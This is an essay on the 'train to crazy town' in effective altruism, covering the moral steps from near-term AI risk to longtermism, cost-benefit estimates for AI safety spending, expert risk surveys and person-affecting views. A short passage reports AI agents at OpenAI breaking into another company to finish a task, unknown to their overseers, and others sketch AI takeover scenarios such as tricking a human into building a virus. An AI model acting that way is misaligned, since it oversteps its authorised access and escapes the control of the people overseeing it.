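# From AI Risk to Exotic Conclusions: What Each Step Assumes and Where People Stop

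## What is the "train to crazy town"?

The "train to crazy town" is a metaphor for a sequence of moral arguments in which each conclusion is stranger than the last and no stopping place is obviously right. It comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They fund malaria prevention, campaigns against factory farming and research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they disagree about how much each should get.

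Each step on this line adds at least one premise to move from one conclusion to a more radical one. Stopping means declining to act on a further step, whether or not one can refute it.

### Where the image comes from

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the image in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a January 2021 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement. Cotra was explaining how the foundation split its giving. Its longtermist side worked on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Its near-termist side worked to help people and animals in more familiar ways.

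Cotra said the near-termists did think future people counted for something. They had funded Target Malaria, an attempt to eradicate the disease, and they valued work of that kind partly because it helps people who are not yet born. They balked at the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument, that so many people could live if humanity settled space that a donor should put almost all their effort into protecting this possibility. "I sometimes think of it as a train going to crazy town," Cotra said. The near-termists get off before that argument determines their priorities, the longtermists stay on, and "there may be further stops".

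In Cotra's account, people get off the train without having found a flaw in the argument. She was unsure whether the near-termist position had a rigorous philosophical defence, but she saw some merit in not staking everything on what rigorous philosophy recommends. She described the longtermists as trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers and the near-termists as trying to be the best utilitarian economists (utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall). The near-termists stopped when the philosophy led to a very odd conclusion and also required giving up every other goal.

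The phrase spread, and other writers described different stops. In the Vox article *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*, Samuel (2022) described a train line with three stations. The first is "weak longtermism", the view that the long-term future deserves more attention than it gets, which Samuel thought anyone worried about climate change probably already believes. The second is "strong longtermism", the view that the future matters more than anything else. The third is "galaxy-brain longtermism", the view that the future matters so much that we should take big risks to make it utopian. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose new book had prompted the article, told Samuel that he was sympathetic to strong longtermism but thought the galaxy-brain version was a mistake. Samuel wrote the article partly to clear up a dispute in which critics treated the weak and strong versions as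 one view. The phrase was still in use in June 2026, when Chappell (2026) used it as the title of *The train to crazy town*.

Samuel's stations all lie within longtermism. There is no agreed list of stops, but for someone who starts from worry about AI, a longer line might run like this:

1. Near-term AI risk: AI systems could kill or disempower people who are alive today, and we should work to prevent that.
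2. Longtermism: people who will live far in the future matter too, and improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.
3. Astronomical stakes: the future could hold so many people that a slightly lower chance of extinction outweighs almost any other good we could do.
4. Suffering risks: a future that large could also contain suffering on an astronomical scale, and preventing this may matter more than preventing extinction.
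5. Tiny probabilities: if an outcome is good enough, even a minute chance of it beats a modest good that is certain.
6. Infinite ethics: the universe may contain infinitely many individuals, and then ordinary ways of adding up value stop working.
7. Acausal cooperation: we may have reason to act for the benefit of agents we can never affect causally, because our choices are evidence of theirs or have a logical tie to them.
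8. Simulation: if simulated minds like ours are common enough, we are probably living in a simulation ourselves.

### The shared method

In the interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith, a philosopher who also worked at Open Philanthropy, explained what keeps people on the train. He described a quantitative, "broadly Bayesian, scope-sensitive" style of philosophy that tries to take seriously how big and strange the world might be. A Bayesian treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in.

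In a hypothetical example, a donor can pay for one of two projects. One is a vaccination project that will certainly save 100 lives. The other is a disaster-prevention project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise kill a million people.

The donor is impartial, so each life counts the same wherever and whenever the person lives. The donor is also scope-sensitive, meaning that the importance of an outcome grows with the number of individuals it affects: here, a million deaths are ten thousand times as bad as a hundred. The donor puts a probability on everything, including a catastrophe with no precedent, for which the figure can only be a judgement. And the donor compares the projects by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

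- Vaccination: 1 × 100 = 100 lives.
- Disaster prevention: (0.001 × 1,000,000) + (0.999 × 0) = 1,000 lives.

So disaster prevention wins by ten to one, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

Removing any of the four parts can change the answer. Suppose all 100 vaccinated people are the donor's compatriots, but only 50,000 of the million are. A donor who cares only about compatriots then gets 50 expected lives from disaster prevention and prefers the vaccines. A donor also prefers the vaccines if their concern levels off, so that no catastrophe counts for more than 50,000 deaths. A donor who refuses to put a number on an unprecedented catastrophe cannot calculate the expected lives saved. Someone who accepts every figure can still choose to save the certain 100 because they think expected value is the wrong rule for low-probability bets.

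With all four parts in place, the numbers can grow without limit, and nothing in the arithmetic shows when the result has become silly. If the catastrophe would cut off a trillion future lives, and the donor counts lives that never begin as a loss (a further, disputed premise), the project's chance of success can fall to one in a billion and its expected value is still 1,000 lives.

The same multiplication works on doubts about ethics itself. As Cotra pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview, someone who gives the longtermist outlook only a 10% or even a 1% chance of being right might still end up giving it all the money, because so much more is at stake if it is right. She saw the same pattern in the case for helping animals. There are so many of them, in such bad conditions and perhaps so cheap to help, that they could claim most of a near-termist's effort even if each one matters 0.001%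 as much as a human. That argument needs no far future and no AI. (Open Philanthropy did not follow the multiplication all the way. It divided its budget among several outlooks, a practice it called worldview diversification.)

### Crucial considerations

An older idea of Bostrom's makes it doubtful that every step pushes towards larger numbers, as the steps so far seem to. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism, defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts, rather than only adjust them. He gives the example of a hiker who relies on a compass while carefully working out the best heading and how much water to carry, and then notices that its magnet has come loose, which undermines all the earlier calculations, however good they were.

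Such considerations can come in series, each reversing the one before. Bostrom called this a deliberation ladder, and one of his examples, part of which he took from the engineer Eric Drexler, is whether to fund nanotechnology:

- Fund it, because it could bring better medicine and clean energy.
- Don't, because it could also bring new weapons of mass destruction.
- Do, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
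- Don't, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money only shortens the time to prepare.
- Do, because serious preparation starts only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts early runs for longer.
- Don't, because superintelligent AI might remove the danger from nanotechnology if it came first, while nanotechnology would do nothing about the danger from AI.

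Even there Bostrom saw no reason to think the ladder had ended. (His next rung was that open opposition would alienate the scientists one hoped to influence.)

This happens much more to people who want to improve the whole future than to people who want a healthy family and a decent career. Bostrom attributed the difference partly to experience. Billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and have learnt from the results, but a thoroughgoing utilitarian cares mostly about things nobody has experienced, such as what advanced civilisations do billions of years from now. The utilitarian's goal can also become unclear, for instance if the world might be infinite. Bostrom suggested changing one's estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, because another such argument so often turns up. That seems right, though he gave no figure for how much less.

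### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith uses the phrase "crazy train" but dislikes both words. In the conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, he objected that calling an idea "crazy" prejudges it. Labeling something "the bad idea" before looking at it will probably affect what one sees. The word also suggests that a person must either dismiss these arguments or lose their mind over them, with no mature way of taking them partly seriously.

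Carlsmith thought the word "train" was the bigger problem because it implies a single line with a fixed order of stops and one destination, where the passenger only decides when to get off. In his view, people come to these questions by different routes, and the ideas don't get steadily crazier along a single scale. Someone can reject longtermism and still have trouble with infinities. There also isn't always a definite, shocking conclusion at the end, since in some places the tools stop working and one has to start building new ones. He preferred a colleague's suggestion, "the wilderness", where there are many paths and a real chance of getting lost.

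Carlsmith noticed that the wilderness metaphor shares a flaw with the train: a hiker, like a passenger, can be in only one place at a time. But a person can find the simulation argument interesting, spend a month studying it and give it some weight without changing how they live. For Carlsmith, a surprising argument is often a clue that he is confused about something, and he sets a much higher bar for acting on it than for studying it.

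These objections seem correct, so the list of eight steps is best read as one possible order, running very roughly from the familiar to the strange. A step does not necessarily follow from the one above it.

### How one step bears on another

Some steps do depend on earlier ones. The claim that suffering risks outrank extinction risks relies heavily on the possibility that the future population will be enormous, so someone who doubts that humanity will ever spread beyond Earth can set most of that argument aside. The train metaphor fits such cases, because a person who rejects an early step doesn't have to deal with the later steps that depend on it.

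Other steps share only a method with the earlier ones. Infinite ethics is the clearest case. If the universe is infinitely large and holds infinitely many happy people, saving 100 lives doesn't change total wellbeing, which is still infinite. This is equally awkward for a donor who bought vaccines and one who tried to protect the far future, because both were adding up wellbeing, so rejecting longtermism doesn't help. Anyone who decides that the method fails here has to explain why it was trustworthy for easier comparisons.

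Peter McLaughlin pressed this worry hardest in *Getting on a different train* (2022). He suspected that the stops add no new premises, in which case it may be impossible to get off before the end of the line. His argument, which he took from the economist Tyler Cowen, concerns any moral theory that can compare every pair of options and in which wellbeing matters. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except, possibly, wellbeing, and we keep adding wellbeing to B. If B eventually becomes better than A, however bad its other features are, then enough wellbeing can outweigh every other value. Otherwise, the value of each added unit must shrink towards zero, and the theory is no longer scope sensitive for large numbers. McLaughlin's own response, in which he had a little over 60% confidence, was to deny that every pair of options can be compared.

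This is a real problem for anyone who accepts the donor's calculation for a million lives but refuses it for a trillion. However, it applies to fewer steps than the word "express" suggests. Acausal cooperation requires a claim about how choices can matter without causing anything, and the simulation argument requires one about how common simulated minds are. Adding more wellbeing to option B doesn't support either claim, so a person can use expected value throughout and still have a reason to reject those two steps.

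A later step can also reverse the advice of an earlier one, as happens on Bostrom's ladder. Carlsmith's 2022 Oxford thesis, *A stranger priority*, covers simulation arguments, infinite ethics and anthropic reasoning (what we should infer from the fact that we exist, and exist here and now). He grouped them because each could disrupt the most straightforward case for strong longtermism, a view that usually comes much earlier in the sequence.

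Concern about suffering risks can overturn an earlier conclusion as well as depend on it. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb for people who care about the long-term future, which was to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. In practice, this means reducing existential risk. But he said the rule would fail if there were a large risk of some "hell scenario", because it might then be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make hell less likely. This reasoning uses the same values and arithmetic that supported preventing extinction. In such a case, someone who had stopped at preventing extinction because it seemed moderate would be making things worse by their own standards.

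## Does worry about AI require caring about the far future?

Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born can still have a strong reason to reduce the risk from AI, provided that two factual claims are true. AI must have a non-negligible chance of causing a catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now alive, and some measures must be able to reduce that chance without too great a sacrifice. The only moral premise needed is that it's worth some sacrifice to keep living people from being killed.

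### What a small cut in risk is worth

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death to decide which roads to rebuild and which pollutants to regulate. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a little more safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, the group would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, so $13 million is a reasonable round number after some years of inflation.

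Suppose a programme cuts the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States:

- Lives saved in expectation: 340,000,000 × 0.001 = 340,000.
- Value: 340,000 × $13 million = $4.42 trillion.

Two adjustments make this less impressive. If the catastrophe would kill five people in nine, its probability must fall by 0.18 percentage points to cut each person's risk of dying in it by 0.1 points. Governments also discount later benefits, and at 7% a year, $4.42 trillion in benefits ten years from now is worth about $2.25 trillion today. That would still pay for a very large programme.

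Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, did this calculation in detail for the US government. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the decade is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

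(Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophes from AI, and these could include a permanent loss of human control that kills few people. Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as mass death, which probably makes the AI part somewhat too high for their purpose.)

They then propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They calculate the benefit twice, first with assumptions deliberately unfavourable to their case and then with ones they consider more realistic.

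| | Cautious | More realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |

About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so even on the cautious assumptions, the package is worth about $517 billion to them alone.

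The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it. They can avoid this problem for pandemics, which have a track record that AI lacks. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

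The AI part of the package is cheap, though, at up to $10 billion. On the cautious assumptions, the benefits to Americans now alive would equal that cost if the spending made a global catastrophe less likely by about 1 in 50,000.

### What longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley want governments to use this ordinary test instead of a longtermist one, partly because the longtermist argument would justify policies so extreme that voters would soon remove a government that adopted them. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in existential risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies.

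They also think it would add little safety, because the best ways to reduce existential risk mostly pass the ordinary test already, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that it is then fatal to civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

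A few projects have almost no benefit to living people, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund these to the extent that citizens want to pay for them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year for refuges. Longtermists are free to persuade people to give more, but Shulman and Thornley think they should commit not to lobby for spending beyond what citizens support.

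The claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one is a judgement. The supporting graph is illustrative and, as the paper says, not to scale. The claim seems right in direction while governments spend so little on these risks.

### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

The best-known estimates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It has had four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its leader in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was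 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

More recent figures are higher. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey in which researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1% at the 25th percentile, 10% at the median and 25% at the 75th percentile. Hanania concluded that the field can't agree on anything. The rise from 5% to 10% may reflect growing worry, but small changes in wording can also move answers by that much.

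None of these numbers is the probability the cost-benefit calculation requires. The 2023 question combines extinction with disempowerment, which might leave everybody alive, and it sets no deadline, so a respondent could be thinking of the 22nd century. There is also good reason to distrust the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that different framings substantially change the results of expert surveys, and that the samples may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in these terms inflates the danger, and that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey's leader thinks people underrate the survey because they misunderstand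 how it works.

The answer depends a lot on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

Other recent surveys ask about events by a set date, but they count much smaller harms as disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business went on as usual. Either a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert forecast of 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while forecasters with a strong track record said 70%. Harms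 on this scale matter to people now alive, but they are far smaller than 5 billion deaths.

The argument for cheap measures doesn't require an accurate estimate of the risk. Even if the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this decade is only 0.1%, far below what most worried researchers think, Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion would break even by removing about 2% of that risk.

### Doubts about the risk

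Some critics reject putting numbers on such an event at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that these predictions resemble religious arguments. Nobody can usefully test a prediction of extinction by waiting to see, but people can test some of the claims that lead up to it, such as the claim that AI agents will break rules to complete a task. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. This is evidence about how agents behave, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could kill billions of people.

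Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, raised a practical difficulty with one popular scenario, an engineered virus. He told Scripps News that a design is not enough, because temperature, sequence and order of assembly all have to be right, and that the most likely result is failure. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that a much smarter system could trick a human into building the virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested that the system could use an automated laboratory.

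Both replies assume a system far more capable than today's. Many people expect one soon because AI has begun to help improve AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) grants that some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. It denies that this alone demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. That is correct, though a person can think such an acceleration is fairly likely before it has been demonstrated.

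The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They also expect people to keep control of AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. In their view, drastic measures meant to guard against superintelligence could do harm, for example by concentrating a useful technology in a few hands.

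The incident at OpenAI counts somewhat against confidence in familiar controls. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Insider.gr, the researchers running the test didn't know that their agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. But a badly contained test is the kind of failure that ordinary engineering can fix.

A more general reply is that doubters need to be extremely confident before they can ignore the problem. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent research and precautions are justified even if there is only a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. People commonly buy insurance against 1% risks, though whether one person should act on their far smaller effect on that chance is a separate question. The argument seems right for research and testing, which cost little and do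 little damage if the worry proves mistaken. It doesn't settle whether drastic restrictions are justified, because Narayanan and Kapoor claim that these carry serious risks of their own.

Some doubts about extinction barely weaken the case for worrying about AI for the sake of people alive today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because an AI that devastated the world's institutions would need some further way to kill all the survivors. But anyone who counts only living people will find a disaster that kills 7 billion nearly as bad as one that kills everybody. The distinction matters far more to a longtermist, who cares about what the survivors' descendants could go on to do.

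### Who stops here?

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) thought effective altruists were making a simple warning needlessly difficult by first asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. They could instead say that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He did think that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists could disagree in principle. His example is a choice between certainly saving a billion people from poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the short-termist values each option at 100 million lives, but the longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war.

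Alexander doubted that such choices come up much. By his arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good global health charities could save for about $30 million. He didn't think longtermists were asking for $30 million for so small a chance. His advice was mostly about communication, and he wanted philosophers who really were longtermists to keep saying so.

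Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, goes further and leaves the longtermist premise out of his own thinking too. He argues in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in his lifetime, plus a 0.1% chance of one from biology, is enough to justify what effective altruists do about these risks. He says in the version on the Effective Altruism Forum that he doesn't really identify as a longtermist and gives distant future people significantly less weight than people now alive, but that this has basically no important implications for his actions.

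Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument depends even less on the far future. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. With a probability that high, the deaths of everyone now alive are reason enough to stop. A reader who is indifferent to later generations can therefore accept their conclusion, though this doesn't mean that Yudkowsky and Soares are indifferent themselves.

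Most of the public warnings in 2026 were about danger to people alive today. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, though this was a personal estimate and he considered the risk from today's models low (Financial Express, *'AI could kill all humans'*). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, spoke of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). "Irreversible" refers partly to the future, but Christiano also said that most people could die (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

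OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace and outside evaluators. Neither proposal depends on a view about distant generations. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

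People may warn about present deaths because such warnings persuade, as Alexander recommended, so a warning of this kind doesn't show that the speaker cares only about people alive today. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war and doesn't appeal to future generations, so people could sign it whatever their views on future generations.

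In a reply to Alexander posted beneath the article, William MacAskill gave the best reason to think the missing premise still matters. He worried that people recruited with a claim about means might not share the goal. If progress in AI slowed and the near-term danger shrank, they might leave. They might also decide that safe AI would benefit them so much personally that the risk was worth taking, and try to speed up its development.

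A rough calculation supports him on the second point. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of a world population of 8.3 billion. Suppose, very optimistically, that safe superintelligent AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths. Counting each death equally, delaying it by a year would be about as bad for living people as a 0.7% chance that everyone dies. Someone who counts only living people should therefore favour the delay if they think a year of extra safety work would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. If they put the whole risk at 1%, they should favour it only if that year would remove more than two-thirds of the risk. A much smaller reduction would be enough if they also counted the generations who would never be born.

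## What turns concern about AI into concern for the far future?

Counting future generations requires four premises that the case for protecting living people does not need. The first is that future people matter as much as people today. The second is that there will be a great many of them, at least in expectation. The third is that something we can do now will have effects that last until they are alive. The fourth, which applies when the danger is extinction, is that it is a loss when good lives never begin.

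The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill built the best-known argument for strong longtermism on these premises. They published it as a working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), and a later version is a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. In outline:

1. A benefit matters equally whenever it happens.
2. The expected number of future people is vast.
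3. Some things we can do now would improve the far future in expectation, and the improvement would last.
4. If extinction stops good lives from beginning, that is a loss, and it grows with the number of lives.
5. We should rank options by expected value.
6. So in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future.
7. When the stakes are very high, we ought to choose one of the best options, provided that this breaks no serious moral rule and costs us comparatively little.
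8. The most important decisions today meet those conditions.
9. So in those decisions, we ought to choose an option that is among the best for the far future.

Line 6 is a claim about value, which Greaves and MacAskill call axiological strong longtermism. Line 9 is a claim about what we ought to do, which they call deontic strong longtermism. Several critics accept the claim about value, at least for the sake of argument, but reject the claim about duty.

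### The comparison with bednets

Greaves and MacAskill use "the far future" to mean everything after some distant date, such as 100 years from now. Their benchmark for doing good before then is distributing malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000. A billion dollars would save about 250,000 lives if the nets stayed equally cost-effective at that scale.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" lists several future scenarios, the smallest of which has 10 billion people living in each century for a million years, or 100 trillion people in all. If extinction would destroy that future, spending a billion dollars on preventing it does more good than spending the money on bednets as long as it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 400 million. For someone who counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive, it would have to lower the probability by about 1 in 33,000. The premises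 about future people therefore make the required reduction roughly 12,000 times smaller. Thorstad, among others, thinks that longtermists greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk.

A gap of that size is enough for line 6. Suppose the best option for the far future yields 100 units of benefit there and does no net harm before then, while the best option for the near future yields 1 unit in the near future. Any option worth at least 90 units overall must get at least 89 from the far future, because at most 1 can come from the near future. So, leaving out options that harm the present, every option near the top of the overall ranking is also near the top for the far future. This can be true even if bednets do an enormous amount of good.

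Effects that last into the far future are hard to find. We can rarely predict what an action will do in 500 years, and Christian Tarsney has modelled how our influence might fade. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow might be another. But the value of merely speeding up progress does not grow with the length of humanity's future, according to a chapter summary in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary thread* on the 2025 volume. For example, a cure that arrives ten years early helps ten years' worth of patients, whether humanity lasts for a thousand years or a billion.

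### From "best" to "ought"

Most people think giving a kidney to a stranger is very good but not required. So even if line 6 is true, the argument needs another premise to reach a claim about duty. Greaves and MacAskill use line 7, a principle philosophers call stakes-sensitivity. It allows for rules against killing or breaking promises, and for some freedom to favour one's own projects. But when a philanthropist chooses between bednets and AI safety research, neither option breaks such a rule, and both cost the philanthropist the same amount.

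Charlotte Unruh, who also has a chapter in the volume, rejects the principle. She argues that the duty to help others may be limited by its nature. On this view, we must help often enough, but we can choose whom to help and how, and we have no general duty to do the most good. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied to her in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*. He imagines someone whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to save a drowning person. He thinks it would be indecent to refuse to press it on the grounds that one's own cause is music. If a second button supports the arts and only one button can work, some people may think it permissible to choose the arts. But if the first button would stop a genocide, he thinks choosing the arts would be indecent.

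Chappell also thinks the dispute about duty matters less than it seems, because good people deciding where to give want to do what is most worth doing, not just the minimum required of them. That seems right about serious donors. The genocide example does show that high stakes can make an act a duty, but it leaves out uncertainty. The person at the button knows pressing it will work, while the philanthropist has only a small chance of making any difference.

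### How much would have to change

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) argue that the standard argument for strong longtermism, even if all its premises are true, supports something much more modest than reorganising the whole of life around the distant future, which strong longtermism seems to demand. They distinguish two views, minimal and expansive longtermism.

According to minimal longtermism, it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. These may be the only risks worth addressing for the sake of the far future, which may be irrelevant to most decisions. If the world spent, say, 2% of its income on reducing these risks, the best remaining projects might be no better than providing bednets to prevent malaria.

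Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, and that effects on the far future largely determine which option is better in nearly every decision nearly everyone makes. On this view, that would remain true for decades even if more than half of the world's income went to improving the far future.

Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true but that the arguments for it are much more speculative. They do find some indirect measures plausible. Better education, for example, might produce voters who demand better policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and scientists who can carry them out. The effect of faster economic growth is less clear. It might shorten a dangerous period in history, but it might also bring powerful AI before the governments and companies that control it develop better values.

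If only minimal longtermism is true, the word "longtermism" may be misleading. Greaves and Tarsney point out that it would then be equally true, and more informative, to say that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on technological existential risk. Scott Alexander and Neel Nanda similarly advised leaving the far future out of the pitch. But the premises about future people still affect how much a small reduction in risk is worth.

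### If nobody comes after us

Line 4 is the premise people most often reject. Suppose a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people now alive, and each loses 40 good years. Without the catastrophe, 100 trillion more people would live after them, each with 80 good years.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing overall. The loss from the catastrophe is then 320 billion good years for people alive now, plus 8 quadrillion for people who would have lived later. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The 100 trillion future people never exist if the catastrophe happens, so it isn't worse for them, and only the 320 billion years count. That would still be the worst disaster in history, but it is only 0.004% of the loss on the total view.

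When Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told people how much he valued the far future, they often answered with a person-affecting view, which he had once held himself. In his interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis defended longtermism, explained that such views divide possible people into "extra" people and everyone else. Depending on the version, the extra people are those who don't exist yet, those who never will, those whose existence depends on our choice, or those who exist in only one of the two outcomes we are comparing.

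Beckstead's main objection is that on a strict person-affecting view, extinction basically doesn't matter except for its effect on people already alive. To set that effect aside, suppose everybody alive becomes infertile, doesn't mind, and enjoys a long and comfortable life. The view implies that nothing has gone wrong. Some people accept this, and I see no contradiction in it, but many who like the slogan "worse for someone" probably wouldn't.

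A moderate version, on which extra people count for less, does not help much. If each counts for a thousandth of a living person, 100 trillion of them would still count as much as 100 billion living people, or 12 times the present population. Beckstead also thinks moderate views go wrong in ordinary cases. If one health programme would protect some young children alive today, and another would protect a larger number who will be born in a few years, it is hard to believe that the first is better because the other children don't exist yet.

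One objection to the total view is that it seems to imply that people should have as many happy children as they can. Beckstead replies that adding a happy person can be good without anyone having a duty to do it. Such a duty would be a heavy burden on people who don't want children, and people could do far more good by donating time and money than by having children.

Another way to reject line 4 is to hold that good lives add value only up to a limit. Beckstead tests this with a story in which world leaders plan an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations, then learn that a huge and happy civilisation once existed in an unreachable part of the universe. If value levels off, this discovery makes the defence less important, because the universe already contains so much good. That seems absurd, though a person could avoid this conclusion by applying the limit only to what happens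 from now on.

### What a person-affecting view leaves standing

A person-affecting theorist can still care about the far future, because not every longtermist aim depends on creating more people. Which aims survive depends on the details of the view:

| Aim | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | Matters mostly for the sake of future people | Matters only for the sake of people who would exist anyway |
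| Prevent future lives of misery | Matters in proportion to their number | Matters as much, if a life not worth living counts as bad for the person who lives it |
| Make good future lives better | Matters in proportion to the improvement | Matters if the same people would exist either way, or if the view ignores who they are |

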